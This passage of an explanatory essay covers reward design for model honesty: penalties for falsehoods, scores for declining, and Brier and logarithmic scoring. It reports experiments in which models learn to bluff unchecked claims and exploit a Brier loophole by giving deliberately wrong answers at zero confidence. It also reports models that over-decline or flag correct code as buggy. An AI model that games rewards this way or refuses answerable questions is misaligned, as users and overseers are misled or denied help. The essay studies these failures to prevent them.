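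## Can a penalty teach a system to recognise falsehoods it now misses?

Sometimes it can. Each penalty changes the model slightly, so a model that cannot recognise a falsehood at one point in training may be able to later. Whether these changes add up to better recognition depends on why the model missed the falsehood. The relevant information may have been out of reach, it may have been available but not affected the answer, or the model may have lacked a particular fact that training could have taught it.

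The model cannot detect a misprint that both reference works copied, so repeated penalties change only how often it states a year when two works agree. Some ignorance of this kind is unavoidable. According to *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), Kalai and Vempala showed in 2024 that, for certain classes of facts, even a well-calibrated language model must state falsehoods at some minimum rate.

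### Information the model had but did not use

A penalty could teach a model to notice contradictions within its sources. Suppose that 4 of the 10 misprints have the contradiction mentioned earlier, where an engineer attended the opening but died before the printed year. A model that overlooks this states all 100 years and scores 90 − 30 = 60 points. A model that compares the dates and declines those 4 questions scores 90 − 18 = 72.

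| Treatment of falsehoods | States all 100 years | Declines the 4 contradicted years |
|---|---|---|
| −3 for each | 60 | 72 |
| 0 for each | 90 | 90 |
| +1 for each, as if it had been true | 100 | 96 |
| Class average of 0.6 for every statement | 60 | 57.6 |

Only the −3 penalty makes comparing the dates worthwhile. Class averages had the same expected effect as the penalty, with less noise, as long as the model could not tell one strong question from another. Once the model can tell them apart, class averages discourage it from using the difference, because it gives up 0.6 points for each question it declines. A developer could compute a separate average for questions with contradictory dates, but would have to notice the contradictions before the model did.

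A training update on one question mostly affects questions that the model represents in a similar way. Statements on the 4 contradicted questions always lose 3 points, while statements on the other 96 earn 0.75 on average. If the contradiction affects the model's internal representation of the pages at all, training can teach the model to treat the two groups differently. A model that writes out its reasoning may also compare the dates by chance in a few samples, avoid the penalty, and so become more likely to compare dates in future. If neither happens, the penalties have no more effect than penalties for an undetectable misprint.

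Training often repeats questions, which makes memorisation possible too. A model that sees the same 100 bridges many times could learn to decline questions about the 10 with misprinted dates by recognising their names, raising its score on that set from 60 to 90. A penalty does not reveal the right answer, but the model could also learn the correct years if it sometimes guesses them. Neither would help with an unfamiliar bridge, so a developer can check for memorisation by testing the model on new questions, where a habit of comparing dates would still help.

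There is some evidence that models often fail to use knowledge they have. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) cites recent work in which models misstated facts mainly because they failed to recall them, not because they hadn't stored them. In the tests in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, models take a shortcut even though separate questions show that they have the relevant facts. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) examines whether a right-or-wrong reward can improve recall. The model had to answer factual questions without sources or written reasoning, so that any gain would come mainly from better recall. The paper concludes, in its subtitle, that reinforcement learning "unlocks parametric knowledge" (knowledge stored in the model's parameters).

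### A reward that pays for improvement and one that does not

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) compared two rewards that were equal on average at the start of training, but only one grew as the model improved. Their models could either make a claim that earned a fixed reward, b, without being checked, or make an attempt that earned r only if a checker accepted it.

The main task used Datalog, a simple logic language. Each problem gives facts and if-then rules, and the model must decide whether a goal follows from them. It can answer "derivable" with a proof, or "underivable" with a list of everything that does follow. A valid proof earns 1 and a correct list earns r. The answer "derivable" without a valid proof earns b, set at 0.6, and "underivable" without a correct list earns nothing. If the goal does not follow, "derivable" is a false statement that always earns 0.6.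 Bottman and Oblomkov call this a bluff, and they rewarded it deliberately to imitate a grader that cannot check a claim.

Such graders exist in programming. In the second task, the model judged whether a Python function was correct or buggy. A test can confirm a bug if the model gives an input on which the function fails, but no number of tests can prove that a function is correct. The model therefore received a reward of 0.3 for every verdict of "correct", even when the function had a planted bug.

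The remaining task was school maths, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of λ for a wrong answer. Adding λ to all three scores doesn't change how they compare, so this is the same choice with b = λ for "I don't know" and r = 1 + λ for a right answer. Here declining earns the fixed reward, as in the bridge example.

Let p be the share of the model's attempts that the checker accepts before reinforcement learning begins. An attempt earns pr on average and a bluff earns b. The version of GRPO they used, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, should therefore favour attempts when pr/b is above 1 and bluffs when it is below. In Datalog problems with proofs two levels deep, p was 0.77. Setting r at 0.83 gave a ratio of 1.07, and setting it at 0.74 gave 0.95.

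For comparison, Bottman and Oblomkov trained other models under a lottery, which gave a reward of r for the answer "underivable" with probability p, whether or not the accompanying list was correct. At the start of training, an attempt had the same average reward under the lottery as under the checker. But learning to write better lists increased a model's average reward only under the checker.

If a misprint is undetectable, the model's reward depends on luck. A statement in the strong class earns +1 nine times in ten, and nothing the model does with its two reference works can improve those odds. But the same outcome-based reward can teach the model to check for contradictions that it could notice.

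Honesty in these experiments means the share of underivable problems that the model calls underivable. Both models started above 90%. The table gives the share after 100 training steps, or 160 for the ratios 0.92 and 0.95.

| Depth of proofs | pr/b | Honest under the checker | Honest under the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0% in two seeds | 0% |
| 2 | 0.93 | 76% and 35% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.95 | 68–85% in four seeds | 0–1% in four seeds |
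| 3 | 0.92 | 20–47% in three seeds | 0–0.2% in three seeds |
| 2 | 1.07 | 94% and 96% | 87% |
| 2 | 3.0 | 100% | 100% |

At 0.95, a bluff initially earned a higher reward than an attempt, so all eight models began to bluff. Honesty in the four models under the checker fell to between 6% and 48% before recovering. The checker rewarded only correct lists, so these models learned to write better lists from the attempts they still made. Their success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which raised the current ratio to 1.06 or more, and training then favoured attempts. Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race because the success rate has to rise before the attempts disappear.

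A model could also raise its success rate by attempting only the problems it finds easy. Bottman and Oblomkov checked for this by measuring how often the starting model had solved the same problems. By the end of training at 0.95, the share of attempts that the checker accepted had risen by 12 percentage points. About 1 point of that rise came from easier problems and 11 from better answers.

The recovery at 0.92 is less impressive, but the result is a more convincing test of the theory because Bottman and Oblomkov recorded their forecast in advance, using a model of the race fitted to runs at other ratios. They gave each model under the checker a 4–13% chance of ending at least 60% honest, and predicted that every model under the lottery would collapse. None of the three under the checker reached 60%, and all three under the lottery collapsed. From step 60 onwards, every model under the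 checker was more honest than every model under the lottery, as the forecast also implied.

So two rewards with equal averages at the start can lead to opposite outcomes, because only one of them rises as the system improves. But this happened only in a narrow band below the threshold. At a ratio of 0.80, the checker also failed to preserve honesty, and well above 1, the lottery did not harm it. The lottery still did not improve the success rate, which stayed at 0.77 at ratios of 1.07 and 3.0, while the checker raised it to 0.86 and 0.87.

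A false answer also doesn't show that the model failed to recognise the truth. Ten collapsed two-level models still represented the difference between derivable and underivable problems after they had stopped reporting it. Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple classifier to the starting model's internal activity and applied it unchanged to these ten models. Given one problem of each kind, the classifier still ranked them correctly 92–99% of the time, although most underivable problems had moved to the "derivable" side of its original cutoff.

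### How large should the penalty be?

The maths task shows the effect of varying the penalty. The starting model answered 70% of problems correctly, so its break-even penalty was 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. Under a penalty of about 2.9, close to the −3 in the bridge example, answering raises the expected reward only when the model has more than about a 75% chance of being right. The model's accuracy passed 75% within 40 training steps, and at the end of training it still answered 94% of new problems. It declined 11% of the problems it had solved in at most five of eight tries before training, and 1% of the others.

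A penalty of about 9.4 requires 90% accuracy. The two models trained under it reached only 80% and 77%, and they ended up declining at least 99% of problems, including every one that the starting model had solved eight times out of eight. A heavy penalty can therefore stop a model from making the attempts it would have learned from.

A heavier penalty also shows no sign of teaching more. Under a penalty of about 0.6, accuracy rose from 71% to 79% by step 40 in one run and from 73% to 79% by step 60 in the other. The model needed a reward that distinguished right answers from wrong ones, but a quite mild one was enough. Bottman and Oblomkov did not run a lottery on this task, so we cannot tell from the comparison how much of the gain came from checking the answers.

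### Why honesty dips, and when a reward is too generous

The simple threshold of pr/b = 1 compares the payoffs on underivable problems only. But the model trains on derivable problems at the same time, and each update on those makes it more likely to answer "derivable" everywhere. Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that a training step raises honesty only if p̃r/b exceeds 1 by more than a margin κ, where

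$$\kappa=\frac{c}{b}\times\frac{W_o}{W_t}\times s.$$

Here p̃ is the success rate on underivable problems, weighted towards those on which the model still gives both verdicts. W_t measures how undecided the model is on underivable problems, and W_o measures the same for derivable ones. c is what the model loses on average by calling a derivable goal underivable. The coupling s measures how strongly updates on derivable problems affect underivable ones. When s is 1, they have as strong an effect as updates on other underivable problems.

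For the two-level model, s was 1.03, W_o/W_t was 1.57 and c was about 1, so κ started at about 2.7 and even a ratio of 3 was too low for honesty to rise immediately. But the model soon settled the derivable problems, W_o shrank, and κ fell close to zero within about 18 steps. At ratios of 1.07 and 1.25, honesty fell from 99% to 84–94%, then recovered to 94–98%.

The dip was much deeper in the programming task. At a ratio of 1.25, a model based on Qwen2.5-Coder-3B went from recognising 66% of buggy programs to 0% at step 30, then recovered to 39% at step 100. A developer who stopped at step 30 would have concluded that the reward had failed. Training on buggy programs alone removed the dip, but after 30 steps the model called every correct program buggy.

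The same coupling limits how large the reward for detecting errors can be, because too large a reward can teach a model to report errors that do not exist. Bottman and Oblomkov calculated that above a ratio of about 2.2, the incentive to report bugs would outweigh the incentive to accept correct programs. Consistent with this, their two code models accepted 79% and 78% of correct programs after training at a ratio of 2, about as many as before. At a ratio of 3, they found more of the real bugs but accepted only 45% and 52% of correct programs.

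These results suggest starting with a generous reward and cutting it once the model has improved. Bottman and Oblomkov trained the two-level model at a ratio of 3.0 for 100 steps, then cut the ratio to 0.95, calculated with the original p. By then the success rate was 0.87, so the actual ratio was 1.06. The model stayed 89–99% honest for another 100 steps, without the dip that occurred in every model trained at 0.95 from the start.

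The schedule made a larger difference on three-level problems. The generous phase there rewarded only valid proofs and lists, not bluffs, and raised the success rate from 0.66 to 0.77. With the same reward, the ratio rose from 0.92 at the start to 1.07 after this phase. Three further runs from the improved model ended 78–82% honest, compared with 20–47% for models trained on the harsher reward throughout. When the two-level model's generous phase used a lottery instead, its success rate did not rise, and its honesty fell to 29% after the cut before recovering to 83%.

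All these models are small, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, and trained for at most 200 steps. Bottman and Oblomkov placed each threshold between a ratio at which every run collapsed and one at which every run survived, but they tested most of these ratios in only one run. They also ran each setting of the code task only once. The tasks are narrow, and each prompt contains everything needed to find the answer. The experiments therefore support the claim that rewards can teach a model to use neglected information, but they provide no evidence for penalising misprints that no one could have detected.

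### Rewarding truths that the model does not know

Rewarding a statement that is true only by luck may likewise teach a model to assert things it has no basis for. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made an early version of this argument in a 2023 talk about supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce answers written by people or other models. The technology news site The Decoder reported that one of his examples was a question about the title of the Han Solo spin-off film. If the model has already learned the title, training on the correct answer teaches it to give answers it has learned, but if it hasn't, the same training teaches it to make something up.

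Goldberg (2023) spelled out the argument in a post. When a model is trained on an answer it has not already learned, it can memorise that question and answer, which is harmless but of little use, or it can learn a general habit of answering without the relevant knowledge. Developers cannot simply remove such examples, because they do not know which facts the model has already learned. Goldberg expected reinforcement learning to correct the habit, since guesses will usually be wrong and lose points in the long run.

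In the bridge example, this correction depends on the training method and the size of the penalty. Fine-tuning on the true years for the weak class is like giving +1 for every statement, because the training set contains no false answers. Under reinforcement learning, a penalty of −3 for each falsehood outweighs the reward for lucky truths, so the model learns to decline. With a penalty of −1, the 60 lucky truths and 40 falsehoods would still earn 20 points overall, so the model would learn to keep guessing.

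Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, fine-tuned copies of Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, on trivia questions. One copy was trained on correct answers, including answers to questions it could not answer beforehand, and it increasingly gave wrong answers to unfamiliar new questions. A second copy was trained to say "I don't know" to the unfamiliar questions, and it did the same for unfamiliar new ones. A third was trained on just as many "I don't know" labels, but on questions chosen without regard to familiarity, and its tendency to decline did not depend on what it knew.

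In the reinforcement-learning experiments, a correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. The models guessed on unfamiliar questions when declining also lost 3, but declined when declining scored 0. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a blind guess earns 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 on average, which is better than −3 but worse than 0. Lucky guesses earned the same 2 points under both rules, so rewarding them did not in itself make the models guess. Whether the models guessed depended on how the score for declining compared with the average score for guessing.

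Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, measured how learning new facts affects a model's recall of facts it already knows. They fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on sets with different shares of unknown facts, classing a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer in 170 tries. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than familiar ones, and training on them did almost no harm if it stopped early. The harm was large after 50 passes through the data, when the model had learned them all. A model trained only on unknown facts answered 37.5% of test questions correctly at the early stopping point and 25.8% at the end. On the facts that the original model had known best, its accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

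By contrast, training on facts that the model got right with some prompts but not others gave the highest test accuracy, 43.6%, compared with 40.5% for training on the best-known facts. So rewarding a correct but uncertain answer may strengthen recall, but it is risky when the model doesn't know the fact.

Recent work has questioned whether fabrication explains the damage that Gekhman and colleagues found. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) compared Schulman's explanation with two others, limited capacity and interference between similar facts, and found that interference was a main cause. After a model learned that "Bergadena", an invented name that sounds like a city, was in Greece, it began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Linking a meaningless code such as "Loc_fcfb42" to Greece had no such effect, even with many new facts. If the model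 had learned to answer without knowing, both kinds of name should have caused these mistakes. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports the related finding that newly learned answers become more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

This does not refute Schulman, because the two lines of work concern different errors. Interference explains why a model starts to get familiar facts wrong. Schulman's claim was about what a model does when it doesn't know the answer, and Kang and colleagues found that in such cases models copy the way their training handled unfamiliar questions.

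Training on poorly known facts can also make a model less likely to use information it has stored. *PRISM* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Ghosal and colleagues in which such training weakened the model's use of cues specific to the subject. The model then gave generic, plausible answers even when it had stored the right one. Rewarding a model for statements that are true only by luck could therefore undo what it learns from penalties for falsehoods.

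Reinforcement learning offers some protection, because a model has to produce an answer before that answer can be rewarded. A name that a model fails to produce in 170 tries will almost never earn a reward. Answers that are true by luck are a greater danger when few answers are plausible, as with a test question that has four options or a year printed on the only web page about a bridge.

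## Does letting the system state its confidence solve the problem?

Letting the system state its confidence solves much of the problem. Suppose a model says there is a 90% chance that a bridge opened in 1894, and the year turns out to be a misprint in its source. The model's statement is not false, because one wrong date does not show that the 90% estimate was wrong. With a suitable scoring rule, the model earns its best average score by stating exactly the probability that its evidence supports. The grader only has to know whether the year was right, not whether an error was excusable. But the model still loses points for the misprint, and a developer who waives that penalty teaches the model to claim certainty. The method also requires the model to state a number or decline to answer, and most chatbot prose does neither.

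### Matching the penalty to a confidence level

If a true statement earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a false statement loses c points, answering is worthwhile only when the probability of being right is above c/(1 + c). A developer who wants the model to answer only above a confidence of t therefore needs a penalty of c = t/(1 − t). The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% (as in the bridge example), 9 for 90% and 99 for 99%, where one error has to cancel the points from 99 true statements.

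Most tests of language models have no such penalty. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this is why models still make things up after training. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, any guess with some chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used this kind of grading. A model that always guesses will therefore outrank an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty, and adding a few tests for hallucination will not change that. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published a peer-reviewed version in *Nature*, titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

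Kalai and colleagues propose stating the confidence threshold t and the penalty for a wrong answer, t/(1 − t), in the question. (Their example for 75% gives the penalty as 2, but the formula gives 3.) If the threshold is hidden, no single model is best, because heavier penalties favor more cautious models. If it is stated, one model can do best at every threshold by declining to answer whenever its chance of being right is below t. They add that students might call a test unfair if it deducted an unspecified number of points for errors.

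OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, concludes that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Abstaining can prevent errors caused by misprints, but only if the model also withholds many correct answers. With a 95% confidence threshold, the model would withhold all 10 misprinted years and the 90 correct ones.

### Training with a score for "I don't know"

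In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested a reward with three levels: +1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a false answer. This sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50%. They trained two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, on CRAG, a set of factual questions. They compared this with a two-level reward that scored "I don't know" −1, the same as a false answer. The table shows results on CRAG for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct when it had retrieved documents to consult.

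| Training | Correct | False | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% |
| Two-level reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-level reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

The three-level reward halved the share of false answers compared with the two-level reward, but it lowered accuracy by 3.7 points. On a subset of questions that almost no method could answer, the model trained with the three-level reward declined to answer 84.5% of the time and gave false answers to the rest. The model trained with the two-level reward answered falsely almost every time.

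Some models learn to decline too often. Without documents, the three-level reward cut Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's false answers from 61.4% to 12.9% on average across four test sets, but its correct answers also fell, from 22.7% to 18.6%. Another method, which fine-tunes a model to say "I don't know" to every training question it got wrong in all of 256 tries, did much worse on an unfamiliar subject. After this training on CRAG, a model that had solved 83.0% of the school maths problems in GSM8K solved only 2.4% and declined 91.3%. The model trained with the three-level reward solved 84.6%.

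Wei and colleagues also varied the score for declining to answer. If declining earns *a* points, answering has the higher expected score when the chance of being right exceeds (1 + *a*)/2. A score of −0.5 for declining therefore sets the threshold at 25%, and a score of +0.5 sets it at 75%.

| Score for declining | Threshold | Correct | False | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
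| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

They conclude that a score of 0 for declining works best, but they judged the models by the share of correct answers minus the share of false ones, which also gives no credit for declining. If each "I don't know" earned half a point, the model trained at +0.5 would come first, by about 52 points to 49. The right score for declining depends on how much harm a falsehood does, so a training experiment cannot determine it.

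TruthRL uses GRPO with division by the group's standard deviation. In the bridge example, that division moved every threshold to 50%, but TruthRL's model still declined more often when declining earned a higher reward. This is probably because the model's answers to the same question varied, so right and wrong answers often appeared in the same group and the division rescaled the rewards for both equally.

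Another variant was meant to account for what the model could know. On questions the model had failed in all 256 tries, "I don't know" earned +1 and any other answer earned −1. Adding this rule to the three-level reward lowered the average truthfulness score from 25.6 to 23.2. Wei and colleagues suggest that the list of unknown questions went out of date as the model learned.

### Scoring a stated probability

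A model that can state a probability has more options than answering or declining. The best-known rule for scoring stated probabilities is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for forecasts in 1950. The loss is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. In the strong class, where 90% of the years are correct, three possible reports compare as follows.

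| Stated probability | Loss if true | Loss if false | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |

In general, if a statement is true with probability p and the model states q, the average loss is

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=p(1-p)+(q-p)^2.$$

The term p(1 − p) is the penalty due to luck, which is 0.09 here regardless of the stated confidence. The term (q − p)² is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero only when the report is honest.

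A model that honestly states 0.9 loses 0.81 on a misprint and 0.01 on a correct year. The larger loss is needed to make 0.9 a better report than 1.0, even though that loss looks undeserved. If a grader waived it, the average loss in the strong class would be 0.9(1 − q)², where q is the stated confidence, and the best report would be 1.0.

Even a partial waiver distorts the report. If the grader halves the loss for every falsehood, the best report becomes p/(p + (1 − p)/2), which is about 0.95 in the strong class and 0.75 in the weak class. The model would then report 75% confidence in its weak statements, just meeting the 75% standard, although only 60% of them are true. Replacing each loss with the average loss for that class and report would remove the effect of luck without changing the incentive, as class averages did for flat statements.

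A good score also requires more than calibration. If a model is right on 90% of questions with strong evidence and 60% of those with weak evidence, and there are equal numbers of each, it can state 0.75 every time and be perfectly calibrated. But the user can't tell the two kinds apart. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) gives this as a reason not to rank methods by calibration error. The Brier score gives an average penalty of 0.1875 for always stating 0.75, and a lower one of 0.165 for stating 0.9 on the strong questions and 0.6 on the weak ones.

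Thresholds and probabilities are closely related. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, build on earlier work that combines the penalties for many thresholds into one score. Imagine that the grader asks the same question at every threshold t between 0 and 1. A model that states q answers at all thresholds below q and declines at all those above. If the grader gives each threshold a weight w(t), the total rewards for a right and a wrong answer are

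$$f(q)=\int_0^q w(t)\,dt,\qquad g(q)=-\int_0^q w(t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt.$$

If the weight on each confidence threshold t is w(t) = 2(1 − t), a system that reports confidence q scores 1 − (1 − q)² when its answer is correct and −q² when it is false. This is one point for a correct answer minus the Brier loss. A penalty of 3 for falsehoods puts all the weight on the 75% threshold. When the weight is spread over every threshold, the system's expected score is highest if it reports its exact probability.

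### A loophole in the Brier score

A model that chooses both its answer and its confidence can exploit a reward based only on the Brier score. It can give an answer it knows to be wrong, state a confidence of 0 and lose nothing, whereas an honest answer in the strong class loses 0.09 on average. The extra point for a correct answer removes this incentive. An honest report then earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average, which is 0.81 in the strong class and 0.36 in the weak class, so an answer that is more likely to be right always earns more on average.

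The point for a correct answer has to be large enough relative to the Brier loss. If the loss counts double, a model that honestly reports its probability p of being correct earns p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1) on average, which is negative when p is below one half. On hard questions, the model would then do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns zero.

Tan and colleagues found both effects in a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters. When they trained it with the Brier score alone, its accuracy fell to almost zero on every dataset, and it sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The results below are for questions about short texts, some of which had been removed.

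| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier loss | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier loss | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |

Doubling the loss did the most damage on hard questions, as the theory predicts. On one set of maths problems it made almost no difference, but on a harder set it reduced accuracy to zero.

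### Training models to report their confidence

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) used the reward of one point for correctness minus the Brier loss. Their main experiment resembles the bridge example because the quality of the evidence varied. It used HotpotQA, a dataset in which each question requires facts from two paragraphs. They removed both paragraphs from a third of the questions, one from another third and neither from the rest, always leaving eight paragraphs in the prompt. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 of these questions and also tested it on six other datasets.

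| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration error, six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correctness minus Brier loss | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The new reward almost eliminated the calibration error on the training task and had little effect on accuracy. It also reduced that error more than a change of instructions did. The model in the last row wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before stating a number, but even without that analysis its calibration error was only 0.09. The model trained on correctness alone had an error of 0.34 when it wrote such an analysis.

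Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, closed the loophole in a different way. Their model first gave an answer, and training then scored only its stated confidence in that answer, so it could gain nothing by answering badly. They used the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident errors more than the Brier score does. A stated confidence of 0.9 loses 0.11 if the answer is right and 2.30 if it is wrong. The loss for a wrong answer grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches 1, so they capped it. On the trivia questions in TriviaQA, calibration error for Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 0.346 to 0.023, while accuracy stayed at 63.1%. The chance that a right answer received a higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 59% to 86%, so the model had become better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, instead of just lowering its confidence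 in every answer.

### Forecasts that no evidence could have settled

Someone could in principle have found the bridge's true opening date in an archive, but the information missing from a forecast does not exist yet. A model may have good reason to give a new bridge a 90% chance of opening by December, even if a flood in November then delays it. Training on forecasts is therefore the clearest test of whether outcome-based rewards work when the outcome depends partly on luck.

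*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on questions about real events, with the negative Brier loss as its reward. The paper tried two scores for responses without a valid probability: −1, the worst possible, and −0.25, the score a 50% forecast earns whatever happens. Even with the second score, a model with any relevant information would do better on average by using it. According to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026), one 14-billion-parameter model trained with a proper scoring rule matched the reported accuracy of larger frontier models and was better calibrated.

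If the questions are about past events, a model may have read about the outcomes in its original training data. *FutureWorld* (2026) avoids this by training on questions that are still open. The model searches for evidence, gives a probability and receives its reward once the outcome is known. The paper used the same 500 questions to test the versions saved on each of eight consecutive days of training, and reports that training improved the predictions.

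*AlphaBet* gives a reason such rewards can teach good forecasting despite the luck. It divides the gap between a model's score and the best achievable score into two parts: an information gap, from evidence the model failed to gather, and a reporting gap, from probabilities that don't fit the evidence it has. Failing to look up the construction schedule adds to the information gap. The flood adds to neither, because it would have lowered the best possible forecaster's score too. On average, then, a model can raise its score only by finding more evidence or by giving probabilities that better fit the evidence it has.

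The choice of scoring rule still affects which errors a model makes. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained models on real events under five proper scoring rules. Under all five, a model gets its best expected score by reporting its true confidence, but the trained models made different errors. The one trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score, while the one trained on the logarithmic score had the lowest calibration error. Tan and colleagues offer a partial explanation. Two rules can have the same optimal answer but penalize small departures from it differently, so a model that hasn't fully learned the task will tend to err in the direction with the smaller penalty.

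Luck also remains a problem for individual forecasts. Xu et al. warn that rewarding a single outcome can encourage reasoning that merely rationalises what happened. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) similarly objects that a lucky guess may be right and a well-supported forecast wrong, and uses rubrics to score how well the model did its research. Bereket and Leskovec suggest estimating the probability of each chance outcome directly and training the model to match it. This would remove most of the luck, but it requires observing similar events repeatedly, and many events happen only once.

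### Too few outcomes, and new topics

A scoring rule rewards honesty only on average, and that advantage may take many questions to show. In the strong class, stating 0.9 beats stating 1.0 by an average of just 0.01 per question, while the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.06. A developer would need about 144 questions to bring the standard error down to half the advantage. With only 10 questions based on a particular kind of evidence, there is a 35% chance that every answer will be right, in which case claiming certainty will score higher. A model can pool what it learns from similar kinds of evidence, but only if it judges correctly which kinds are similar.

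The grader's answer key can cause the same error. If the key came from the book with the misprints, all 100 strong years would count as correct, and the system would score best by reporting a confidence of 1.0. Tan and colleagues warn that grading errors can distort the confidence a model learns to state.

Confidence that is accurate on one subject may be wrong on another. Damani and colleagues' model still had a calibration error of 0.21 on the six unfamiliar datasets. Its confidence in incompatible answers to the same question could also add up to more than 100%. Training on trivia reduced the calibration error of Bani-Harouni and colleagues' model from 0.448 to 0.115 on medical questions, but not on common-sense questions, where the error was 0.282 before and 0.293 after.

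Other evidence is more encouraging. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on maths and tested it on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions. Its calibration error was similar to that of Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two leading models of that year, although it answered far fewer questions correctly. *RL-ARC* (2026) tries to improve calibration further by having the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the results apply to the largest systems.

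### Flat statements and long answers

People rarely want a percentage attached to every sentence. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model announcing that it is "1/365 certain" of someone's birthday. They note that a model can also express doubt by hedging, leaving out details or asking a question. It could say that the bridge opened "in the 1890s", which may be true even if the exact year is a misprint. But a grader has to decide how much credit to give an answer that is vague but true, and what probability a word like "probably" conveys. Tan and colleagues leave open whether a model without enough information should say so with full confidence or offer a guess with almost no confidence.

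If the model states "The bridge opened in 1894" without giving a probability, the grader can only apply a threshold, and the model again receives the full penalty of t/(1 − t) because of the misprint. Someone also has to choose t. Evans and colleagues let the acceptable risk of falsehood depend on context, so a model would need to learn that the same unqualified statement requires stronger evidence in a medical answer than in casual conversation.

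Long answers make the choice harder. Suppose a biography contains 20 claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being true. The chance that all 20 are true is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The basic framework of Kalai and colleagues treats an answer as false if it contains any error. With a 75% confidence threshold, a grader using this rule would teach a model not to write the biography, even though every claim in it is well supported. Kalai and colleagues suggest that counting the errors would be more natural.

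Scoring each claim separately lets the model raise its total by adding safe but trivial facts. With a penalty of 3 for a false claim, a claim that is 95% likely to be true scores 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.8 points on average. Averaging over the claims removes the reward for length, but safe facts still raise the average. Tan and colleagues describe a 2026 method in which the model attaches a confidence to each sentence and receives a logarithmic score for it. Even then, several claims may depend on the same source. If a biography of the engineer takes five dates from the book with the misprints, all five may be wrong together, and stating 90% confidence in each date separately would make the biography look better supported than it is.

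## Can a judge decide what the system could have recognised?

A judge cannot directly observe what a system could have recognised, but can check what similar systems conclude from the same information. Evans and colleagues base their test for negligence on that comparison, and it works well for the bridge example if the judges' scores are accurate. But a judge's errors tend to repeat from one question to the next, so they do not average out as luck does. A judge who forgives every well-supported falsehood also gives a system a reason not to look for better evidence.

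### The negligence test, step by step

The evaluators first decide whether the statement is unacceptably likely to be false. They may use everything anyone knows, including facts that emerged after the statement, so in the bridge example they may read the newspaper archive. Evans and colleagues suggest that the evaluators could be experts, a decentralised group like Wikipedia's editors, or AI systems. They should understand the subject at least as well as the system does. Otherwise they must either penalise claims they cannot check, and lose the benefit of the system's greater knowledge, or accept those claims and let the system lie freely.

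Next, the evaluators establish what information the system had when it made the statement, including anything it could easily have looked up. If the developer or owner should have given the system some information and did not, Evans and colleagues would plausibly hold that party responsible, as if the system had made the false statement knowingly. A system that had good reason to believe a source is not negligent when it repeats the source's mistake. If it had no good reason, whoever built or instructed it is at fault. If the source was another AI system, that system may have been the negligent one.

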